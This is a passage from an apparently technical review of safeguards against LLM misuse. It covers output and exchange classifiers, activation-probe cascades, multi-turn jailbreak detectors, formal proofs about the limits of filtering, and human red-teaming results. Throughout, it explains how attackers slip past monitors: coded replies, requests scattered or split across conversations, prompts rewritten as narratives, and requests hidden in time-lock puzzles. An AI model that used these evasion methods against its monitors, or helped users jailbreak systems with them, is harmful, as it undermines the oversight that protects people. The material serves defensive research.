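pₖ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₖ) + ω · max σ(zⱼ), with the maximum over all j up to k

At first ω is 0, and the classifier learns from every position separately. Over the first three-quarters of training, ω rises to 1, and the prediction becomes the highest probability at any position so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where one score above the threshold ends the reply. Starting with the maximum would make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring position would contribute to learning.

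The classifier also has to stop a reply before the user receives harmful content. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%. Sharma and colleagues then took the replies that the output classifier had caught and cut each one off where the classifier would have stopped it. Of these fragments, 117 were still harmful, or 1.17% of all the attempts. The fragments were judged separately, so the test does not cover a user who collects fragments from several blocked replies.

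The same team compared safety training with classifiers on a random tenth of the prompts that red-teamers had written. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a safety-trained version to about 14%. Adding an input classifier to the safety-trained model cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers reduced harmful answers far more than the training did, but the red-teamers had written these prompts for a system with both safeguards. They had often changed the question to get past the classifiers, which probably explains why even the model without safety training gave so few harmful answers. People attacking either safeguard alone would have written different prompts.

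Strict monitoring is hardest on legitimate users whose work is close to the forbidden topic. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes more to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry than to the method.

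### A reply that looks harmless without its input

In the first version of the system, the output classifier reads only the reply. Suppose a developer forbids its model to reveal the combination of a safe. Early in a conversation, the user proposes that the number of each fruit in a shopping list stand for a digit. A few turns later, the user asks for a list, and the model replies, "Three apples, one pear and four plums."

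A classifier that reads only the reply has just a shopping list to score, and more training would not help it. If one in 100,000 lists with exactly these words hides a combination, the correct score for this list is 0.00001, and a threshold low enough to block it would block all the others. An exchange classifier also reads the earlier proposal, so it can recover the digits and give a score close to 1.

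In the first version, the input classifier was supposed to close this gap, and Sharma and colleagues trained it to block attempts to set up a code. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past it by scattering a harmful request through harmless material. These attacks often became easier to detect once the model began to answer, because the reply put the pieces back together, but the input classifier had already run by then.

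Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that scattered the request and disguised the reply, and to 49.0% under another. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

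The exchange classifier first reads the prompt, then the prompt and reply together, checking new tokens in batches as the model writes them. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. It used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced because a larger model now read the replies. Red-teamers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per query in it than in the earlier pair.

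### A cheap probe with a costlier second opinion

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first, about a third the size of the second, screened all traffic and passed roughly 10% to the second. Its threshold could be low because a false alarm only led to a second check. But because it screened everything, it accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation. The January 2026 production system replaces it with an activation probe, which reuses numbers the guarded model has already computed.

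At each token t, the probe combines the activations from all the model's layers into a list ψₜ and computes a score zₜ = W·ψₜ + b, where training sets the weights W and the constant b. For an open 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

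Single tokens can produce stray high scores, so training uses the average of the last M scores, with M = 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

One stray token then contributes only a sixteenth of the average. In deployment, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight also limits the effect of stray tokens and uses less memory.

The probe's training loss is a different answer to the problem of harmless openings. It gives most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

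L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose a probe scores five positions −4, −4, −4, −4 and 3. If the reply is harmful, the last position gets over 99% of the weight and the loss is 0.06. An unweighted average would give a loss of 3.22 and push the probe to raise its scores for the harmless opening. If the reply is harmless, the same scores give a loss of 3.04, compared with 0.62 unweighted. The probe can score the harmless opening of a harmful reply low with almost no penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a single confident false alarm.

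If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system passes the exchange to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The table applies this rule to three exchanges. The scores and the thresholds (0 for passing an exchange on, 2 for blocking it) are invented.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final score | Outcome |
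|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.80 | Blocked |
| B | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.75 | Allowed |
| C | −0.5 | Would have scored 6.0 | None | Allowed without a second check |

In exchange B, the classifier corrects a false alarm. In exchange C, it would have reversed the decision, because the average would have been 2.43, but the classifier never receives the text. An attacker who can keep the probe's score low therefore doesn't need to deceive the classifier.

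For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, alongside the live service, on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached that stage. It used about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used in training. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, attacks got past the probe about 1.4% of the time, slightly more often than they got past the classifier made from Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. The probe's ranking of the attacks also differed more from that classifier's ranking than a second text classifier's did. However,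 the probe was trained on another Constitutional Classifier's verdicts, so it may have copied some of that classifier's mistakes. The test also cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so it did not cover longer inputs.

### Why long inputs can hide an attack from a probe

Long inputs are a particular problem for probes that average over tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their monitors check the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyber misuse and do not read the reply.

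The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. An attention probe takes a weighted average instead:

f = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is a processed version of the activations at token j, vⱼ is that token's score, and the learned vector q determines how much weight the token gets. The full probe adds up several such averages. An important token can count for much more than an ordinary one, but its weight is finite, so enough ordinary tokens will outweigh it.

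The next table shows the effect with invented numbers. An input contains 20 consecutive harmful tokens that score +6 each, and every other token scores −1. A positive result triggers an alarm. The attention probe gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. The fourth column gives the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. The last column shows the drawback of using a maximum. It gives the chance that a harmless input of the same length triggers a false alarm, if each ten-token window has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

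| Tokens | Plain average | Attention-weighted average | Highest ten-token average | False alarm from the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.4 | +5.7 | +6 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | +0.2 | +6 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +6 | 63% |

The maximum is never lower than the harmful passage's score, but every extra window is another chance for a harmless one to score too high. Neighbouring windows overlap, so false alarms would rise more slowly in practice than in the table.

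The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines the two ideas. It computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest result. Other designs take the highest single token, or the highest value of a running average. The results show the same trade-off as the invented example:

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn flagged | Harmless long-context flagged |
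|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% |
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 13.5% |
| Attention-trained probe, highest token | 8.4% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 44.0% |

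The two probes that missed the fewest multi-turn attacks also flagged most of the harmless multi-turn conversations. These were about security and resembled attacks but never turned malicious, so the false alarm rates would be lower on ordinary traffic. All the rates in that column are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test used only 61 conversations. If so, the attention probe raised two false alarms and the selected probe raised seven.

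According to Kramár and colleagues' figures, the attention probe missed most of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long inputs. Yet they describe its weakness on long inputs as triggering too often.

The selected probe nearly solved the problem of long inputs but still missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks. The long inputs were mostly computer code, up to about a million tokens, with a complete harmful request somewhere inside. Taking the maximum score across the input is a good way to find such a request. In a multi-turn attack, the harmful purpose may be clear only from several messages together, and no short passage has to look very suspicious. The activations at each token depend on the earlier text, so a ten-token window can carry some information about the whole conversation, but the probe has to learn to recognize it.

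It had little opportunity to do so, because only 41 of the 3,175 training examples listed were multi-turn attacks. An attention probe that also trained on long inputs, at 22 times the training cost, missed 1.3% of long-context attacks but still missed 29.3% of multi-turn ones. More multi-turn training data might narrow the gap, but Kramár and colleagues did not test how much would be enough.

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer multi-turn attacks than the selected probe but raised more false alarms on the harmless conversations. Its miss rate still rose from 8.6% on short attacks to 13.5% on multi-turn ones. The prompted Gemini model gives a yes-or-no verdict, while each probe has a threshold chosen to balance misses against false alarms on other data. The miss rates therefore partly reflect how each monitor makes that tradeoff.

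Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The cascade clears inputs with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to Gemini. It sent on about 8% of inputs and had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. If the probe wrongly gives an input a very high score, the input is flagged without a second check, whereas in Anthropic's cascade the classifier can overrule the probe.

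### Learning how the turns fit together

A monitor can also be designed to treat the conversation as a sequence of turns. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector, built at the security company Zscaler. A small language model reads each turn separately and summarizes it as a list of 768 numbers. A second network then compares these lists, taking into account the order of the turns and who was speaking. It can also look back at individual words in any turn.

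This saves a lot of computation. A standard language model compares every token in the text with every other, so 24 turns of 256 tokens each require 6,144² comparisons per layer, or about 38 million. Reading the turns separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the second network adds comparatively few.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. When they replaced the second network with a plain average of the turn summaries, the detector caught 75.6% and flagged 4.6%. Averaging turns, like averaging tokens, dilutes the signs of an attack when they appear in only a few places.

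Reading more of the conversation did not help much. Llama 3.3 70B caught 36.2% of the jailbreaks when it read only the last four turns, and 37.0% when it examined the full conversation from three angles and took a majority vote. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turns, but it suggests that a monitor needs to learn how to use them. The Zscaler detector also beat Claude Opus 4.7, which caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%.

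That comparison favours the Zscaler detector because it was trained on the same kinds of attacks as those in the test, while Claude had only a prompt. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that overlapped with the training set, but the harmless conversations in both sets came from the same four collections, and both sets included synthetic attacks that used the same strategies. The test is therefore weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar attacks.

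Jailbreaks also made up 42% of the test conversations, far more than a public chatbot would normally receive. If only one conversation in 1,000 were a jailbreak, then out of a million conversations the detector would catch 921 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and flag about 28,000 harmless ones. Only about 3% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 95.9% in the test. It could serve as the first stage of a cascade, but a developer could hardly let it block conversations on its own.

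The detector keeps only the latest 24 turns and the first 256 tokens of each, while the longest test conversation had 102 turns. In the shopping-list example, the detector would have dropped an agreement made 30 turns before the model wrote the list. Hu and colleagues also define a measure of how early the detector flags a conversation, but they report results only for whole conversations, so a correct verdict might come after the user already has most of the material.

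### Longer histories and realistic harmless conversations

GradSafe is another detector, designed for single prompts. It pairs a prompt with the start of a compliant answer, such as "Sure", and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which training would change the guarded model's parameters to make that answer more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a prompt by how closely its gradient matches a typical harmful one.

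Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, extended this to conversations. They scored groups of consecutive user messages and took the highest score. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

With three-message groups on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic and 0.76 when they came from WildChat. Both tests used the same attacks, from the human-written MHJ collection. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. The real conversations were longer and covered emotional, technical and sensitive subjects that the synthetic ones left out. A monitor's result on a fixed test set can therefore depend as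 much on the harmless conversations as on the attacks.

This detector got worse as it included more history, with an AUC of 0.81 for single messages, 0.76 for groups of three and 0.74 for the whole history. Even in conversations with at least seven user messages, the AUC was 0.86 for single messages and 0.74 for the full history. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the combined gradient away from the harmful direction. Dilution cannot be the whole explanation if the effect reverses on another model, and on Qwen2.5-7B the full history did best, although its AUC of 0.59 was only slightly better than guessing.

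The detector failed on 149 successful conversations from the gradually escalating Crescendo attack, even though Crescendo had not adapted to it. The detector's AUC was 0.50 on single messages and 0.31 on groups of three, where the attacks usually looked safer than ordinary conversations. Crescendo's messages were polite and neutral, and the harmful material first appeared in the model's replies, which the detector did not read. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, did even worse when Sheta and colleagues gave it only the user's messages, with an AUC between 0.14 and 0.19. This is not a fair measure of the classifier, which normally reads replies as well, but it is good evidence that a monitor for gradual attacks needs to read the model's replies.

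### What fixed tests miss when an attacker reacts

Fixed tests can make a complete set of safeguards look very strong. A study of the whole pipeline in the 2026 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* found that nearly every known jailbreak it tested triggered at least one filter. Success rates measured on a model without filters may therefore greatly overstate how well published attacks work on a real product. But no single filter would necessarily catch them all, and a product that ran every filter would also get every filter's false alarms.

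Known jailbreaks are also easier for a monitor to catch than ones written to evade it. A fixed test estimates the monitor's average miss rate over a collection of past attacks, but an adaptive attacker looks for an attack that the monitor often misses and then uses it repeatedly. A monitor with a 1.4% miss rate would still miss about 100 of 7,000 exchanges, and any of them might show an attacker what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks may overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular tests by human red-teamers.

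A recorded conversation also fixes every later message in advance. If a monitor blocks turn four of the five-turn example from the first section, a fixed test counts that as a successful defence and ends there. A real user would now know roughly what the monitor blocks, and could reword the fourth question, return to it later or open a new conversation. The recording includes neither those attempts nor the guarded model's answers to them.

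Even one round of rewriting can make attacks much harder to detect. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each short attack into a narrative that kept its harmful purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate rose from 8.6% on the original attacks to 20.7% on the rewritten ones, and the selected probe's rose from 8.6% to 42.5%. The attention probe's miss rate rose from 10.0% to 43.4%, so the selected probe's design, which solved the problem of long inputs, gave almost no extra protection against rewriting.

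They also gave the attacking model feedback. It had up to ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and after each attempt they told it whether it had got past the monitor and whether the reply was harmful. This worked no better than repeating the first attempt independently. When they also gave the attacking model examples of successful and failed attacks from other runs, it did only negligibly better than independent repetition. These results may reflect how poorly this attacker used the feedback, and a more capable one could benefit much more.

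## Formal arguments about the limits of each safeguard

Experiments cover only attacks that someone has tried. Several researchers have instead tried to prove that some attacks must succeed, however carefully the developer trains the model or builds the monitor. How far these proofs apply to real systems depends on their assumptions.

### A long enough prompt can undo safety training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

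P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. Safety fine-tuning may make α tiny, but the proof needs only that it is above zero. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model continues like the bad source:

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

The attacker cannot change α but can choose s. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two sources never become alike, so each additional sentence drawn from P₋ adds, on average, more than β to the logarithm of the second ratio. The ratio then grows exponentially with prompt length and eventually outweighs any fixed α.

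To state the result, they score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad source averages at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. Some prompt then brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than about

(1/β) · [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

With α = 10⁻⁹, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is (20.7 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10 = 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If further training makes the bad source a billion times rarer (α = 10⁻¹⁸), the result is 4.5, so five sentences are enough.

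The values α = 10⁻⁹ and β = 10 are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, but α = 10⁻¹⁸ is far below their range. Their estimates come from traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, not from dangerous knowledge. Because nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. About three sentences of text from the copy made the safety-trained Llama 2 13B behave badly too, which is close to what the theory predicted.

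Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the model before safety training. This suggests that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, though they leave this effect as a conjecture. In the formula, a fivefold rise in β would cancel the benefit of reducing α from 1% to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

A separate theorem covers conversations, where the model's own replies become part of the text and well-behaved replies raise the odds of further good behaviour. To guarantee success, the attacker must therefore write extra text, and longer replies require more of it. With the values measured for agreeableness, the attacker needs at least 1.5 extra sentences for each sentence the model writes.

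This seems to conflict with the X-Teaming experiments, where attackers succeeded far more often with a limit of eight turns than with a limit of two. But the theorem gives an amount of text that is sufficient, and a skilled attacker may need much less. It also assumes that the model's replies work against the attacker, and an attacker who gets cooperative answers to harmless questions may meet little resistance.

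The strongest assumption is that the model contains a source that stays bad after every prompt. A model may have a small chance of producing one harmful sentence without containing such a source. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, but a useful answer about a complex process would need many. Wolf and colleagues note that the proof could use paragraphs instead of sentences as its unit, but α and β would then have different values.

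The proof does not carry over to monitors. It uses prompts that a badly behaved source is much more likely to write than a well-behaved one, and a monitor could look for that difference. Wolf and colleagues do consider a system that generates n replies and returns the best-behaved one, which lengthens the attack by only ln(n)/β sentences, or 0.7 for a thousand replies when β = 10. Unlike a monitor, however, that system cannot block every reply.

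### A filter with less computing power than the model

Monitors have a different theoretical weakness, which comes from designing them to use little compute. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter much faster than the model cannot catch every harmful prompt. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but slow to solve.

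In the standard version, the solver squares a number t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Cryptographers believe the solver can't skip steps without knowing the primes. For example, if n = 7 × 11 = 77, the starting number is 2 and t = 10, the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The creator knows the primes, so they can divide the exponent 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder, 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16 directly. Real puzzles use enormous primes and values of t.

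Ball and colleagues show that an attacker could hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not, and make the result look like an ordinary prompt. The model can solve the puzzle and recover the request, but the filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one without solving it.

The theorem shows that this can happen with some model, and the model in the proof has a special mode for finding and solving these puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, would need a filter that works for every model. This argument is weaker for a developer that monitors only its own models. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the theorem as proof that filtered systems can never be completely safe. This is fair if "safe"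 means a guarantee for every possible model, but the theorem does not identify a hole in any particular product.

A monitor as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle too, so the theorem does not apply to it. Ball and colleagues set this case aside because a developer could use such a filter in place of the model, and would also have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. Neither reason rules out running the filter alongside the model. A monitor that only allows or blocks text cannot write a harmful answer, even when an attacker deceives it. The main obstacle is that a monitor as large as the model might roughly double the computation for each exchange.

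Ball and colleagues also prove versions that hold against filters more powerful than the model. These versions assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by holding the private key that matches a public one. That assumption could fit a sabotaged model, but not one that was simply trained inadequately.

Reading the reply helps if the harm is easy to recognise there. A plainly written answer about chemical weapons would reveal the disguised request, and an exchange classifier could block it. The theorem about replies concerns harm that takes longer to detect than any efficient filter can run, even one more powerful than the model. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. A model might also lock its reply in a puzzle that the user could spend hours solving, while the monitor has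 to decide at once.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of the work, that filtering requires access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's. An activation probe might need only the access, because the model's activations would include the request once the model had solved the puzzle. Experiments would be needed to test whether a probe would recognise the request. A small text classifier at the start of a cascade would not have access to those activations.

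### A harmful whole made of harmless parts

An attacker may not need to send a harmful request at all. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a harmful text w as a combination of permitted parts:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Here e₁ to eₙ are the parts and S is the structure that joins them. In the five-turn example from the first section, the attacker would ask for each of the four parts in a new conversation and then assemble the document without the model. A perfectly trained model would answer all four questions, and a perfect monitor would allow the answers, because the developer's rules permit them. *Position*, the conference version (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), adds that the attacker could spread the questions over several accounts or over models from different companies. Linking the conversations in one account would then recover only some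 of the parts.

In the most extreme case, the safeguards allow only two different replies, and the attacker extracts a forbidden text one bit per conversation. This attack is possible in principle but far from practical. At eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 conversations, and the input filter would have to allow every request for a coded bit.

The attacker must also know how the parts fit together. For example, a model will supply every letter of the alphabet, but only someone who already knows the forbidden text can put the letters in the right order. Splitting a task is most useful when the parts contain knowledge the attacker lacks and the attacker can work out how to combine them. According to the 2024 version, earlier studies had already produced phishing attacks this way.

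*LLM Censorship* also contains a proof about disguised replies. If the user may have a code that the monitor lacks, any reply could be a harmful text in that code, like the shopping list that hid the combination of a safe. A monitor that reads only replies, and must block every text that could be harmful to someone with the right code, has to allow everything or block everything. But a real monitor can use probabilities, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover monitors that use both inputs and replies. Splitting a task across conversations would still work against monitors that use both.

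Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, make the argument quantitative by measuring how much an attacker learns. If the attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of p₀ before the attack and p afterwards, the leakage is

p · ln(p / p₀)

If the probability the attacker assigns to the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the increase counts as 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 counts as only 0.02. The probability grows ninefold in both cases, but in the second the attacker still thinks the correct answer is very unlikely.

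The test used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, with Llama Guard 3 checking both inputs and replies. Mistral-7B, one attacking model, either split each question into innocent-looking ones or used PAIR, an automated jailbreak that rewrites a prompt until it works. On biology, average leakage was 0.95 with splitting and 0.43 with PAIR. Splitting also triggered fewer alarms, 0.34 per attack against 1.15. On chemistry, average leakage was 0.48 with splitting and 0.32 with PAIR, a difference that could be due to chance. With Llama-8B as the attacker, splitting did significantly better in both subjects. However, the test favoured splitting because it used only questions that Llama Guard flagged when asked directly.

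Glukhov, Han and colleagues also prove a limit on the total leakage. If no single reply leaks more than ε on average, k replies leak at most kε, plus a term for the dependence between replies that is zero in simple cases. When that term is zero, the developer would need ε = 0.01 to keep the total to at most 1 over 100 conversations. One way to do this is to withhold replies at random. If the most revealing reply could leak 0.5, the model could return its real answer only 0.01/0.5 = 2% of the time, and it would withhold the other 98% from honest users too. A more general theorem shows that any defence of this kind limits how much honest users can learn when they want much the same information as attackers.

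The theorem assumes that the attacker's questions are fixed in advance, but in the experiments the attacker chose later questions after reading earlier answers. An adaptive attacker could therefore learn more than the simple formula suggests.

Ordinary multi-turn jailbreaks are easier for an output filter to catch than split tasks, because they still end with a forbidden reply, which an attacker who splits a task never requests.

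### When harmful and harmless transcripts look the same

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a bound that applies to any monitor reading a single transcript. Let P₀ be the distribution of harmless transcripts and P₁ the distribution of harmful ones. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Balanced accuracy, BA, is the average of two rates, the share of harmless transcripts the monitor allows and the share of harmful ones it blocks. Guessing gives 0.5. The bound is

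BA ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of harmless and harmful transcripts, and TV is the total variation distance between them. If A is the set of transcripts a monitor allows, the monitor's balanced accuracy is ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. By definition, the difference in brackets cannot exceed TV, so balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½TV. The same reasoning limits the share of harmful transcripts a monitor can catch to its false alarm rate plus TV. With a TV of 0.3 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, no monitor could catch more than 30.1% of harmful transcripts.

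This bound applies however capable the monitor is. It also applies to an activation probe, because the model computes its activations from the same text, and to a safety-trained model that decides from the conversation whether to refuse.

How much this bound matters for jailbreaks depends on the developer's policy. If the policy forbids certain content no matter who asks for it, two identical transcripts are either both harmful or both harmless, and the bound allows perfect accuracy. It can limit accuracy when the harm depends on what the user intends or has asked elsewhere, because a student and an attacker could then produce the same transcript. An adaptive attacker can reduce TV by imitating harmless users, but may have to give up the most directly useful questions.

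Xu tested monitors on leaks of personal data between customers of a shared AI service, not on jailbreaks. In each session, an assistant stated a value such as a delivery address, which belonged either to the customer who asked or to someone else. When the two kinds of session had identical distributions, nine language models did no better than chance, as the bound requires. Xu then made the leaks obvious, for example by having the assistant give a blood type as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Telling models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%, so most of their shortfall came from not being told what to check.

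When a single transcript contains no useful evidence, the monitor needs information from elsewhere. Xu ran the same request again after changing another customer's data, so that a different answer would reveal a leak. The table gives average balanced accuracy with and without an explicit rule for comparing the answers.

| Information given to the monitor | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
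| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, comparing it with an imagined second run |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

Monitors that read one transcript stayed at chance in sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When monitors were given two actual runs and the comparison rule, two of the seven were near-perfect on short sessions but barely above chance on long ones, losing up to 39 percentage points. The other five held steady or improved. The long sessions still contained the evidence, so the bound does not explain this failure. Developers therefore have to test each monitor on long conversations, because results on short ones may not carry over.

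The sessions were synthetic, and an earlier version of the benchmark had a flaw that two strong language models missed. The leaked value was usually the larger or later of the two, which gave monitors an unintended clue. Correcting the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings, but the bound does not depend on the benchmark. The remedy may not transfer to jailbreaks, because a second run cannot reveal a purpose that the user never mentioned.

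### What the proofs imply for using both safeguards

None of these results measures how much effort a real attack would take. Wolf and colleagues count the sentences in a successful prompt, but not the attempts needed to find it. The attacker in Ball and colleagues' proof works quickly, but the model it attacks is designed to solve the puzzles. Glukhov, Han and colleagues count conversations without estimating the skill needed to choose the questions, and Xu's bound does not measure effort. Developers still have to estimate effort by red-teaming.

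The proofs are more informative about whether the safeguards fail together:

| Argument | Safeguard at risk | Could the other safeguard still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues: a long enough prompt | Safety fine-tuning | Yes, a monitor may recognise the prompt or the harmful reply |
| Ball and colleagues: a disguised prompt | A monitor with much less computing power than the model | Yes, the model may refuse the request after recovering it |
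| Glukhov and colleagues: a task split across conversations | Both | No, if the rules permit every part |
| Xu: indistinguishable transcripts | Both | No, if both judge only the same transcript |

Ball and colleagues' proof assumes that the model answers a harmful request once it has recovered the request from a disguised prompt, so the proof does not show that such a prompt would also defeat safety training. Split tasks, by contrast, get past both safety training and conversation monitors for the same reason.

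Even a modest share of such attacks can make both safeguards fail on the same attacks. Suppose that 20 of 100 attacks are split tasks that pass both safeguards, and that each safeguard independently misses 10% of the other 80. Each safeguard then fails on 28 attacks. If all the failures were independent, both would fail on about 8 attacks, but here both fail on about 21, and the failure correlation φ is 0.64. Better training or a better monitor could prevent only about one of those 21 joint failures, unless the developer also changed the rules or found a way to connect the conversations.

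## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to one safeguard

To estimate how much effort a real attack takes, researchers let people or programs attack a safeguard, see the result and try again. Most of these experiments test one safeguard at a time.

### Human red-teamers against trained models

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which experienced red-teamers at the data company Scale AI attacked four defences. Each defence changes Llama-3-8B itself to resist jailbreaks, and no filter checked the inputs or replies. The red-teamers worked through 240 HarmBench requests in a chat window. Up to three people could try each request, working separately for at most 30 minutes each. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful.

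The table compares their results with those of six automated single-turn attacks. Circuit Breakers, labeled RR in the study, disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
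| Cygnet | 0% in its developers' tests | Not run | 70.4% |

The abstract contrasts success rates above 70% for human attackers with single-digit rates for automated attacks. This contrast fits LAT and Cygnet well, but DERTA was already weak against automated attacks, and Circuit Breakers resisted human attackers almost half the time. The automated results also poorly predicted how the defenses would rank against human attackers. Cygnet had resisted every automated attack in its developers' tests, yet people broke it more often than Circuit Breakers.

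Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and 92% of those on HarmBench requests used more than one turn. But Li and colleagues did not isolate the effect of using multiple turns. Their red-teamers could also send unlimited messages, adjust the randomness of the replies and leave a difficult request to another red-teamer. Li and colleagues suggest restricting people to a single turn in future work.

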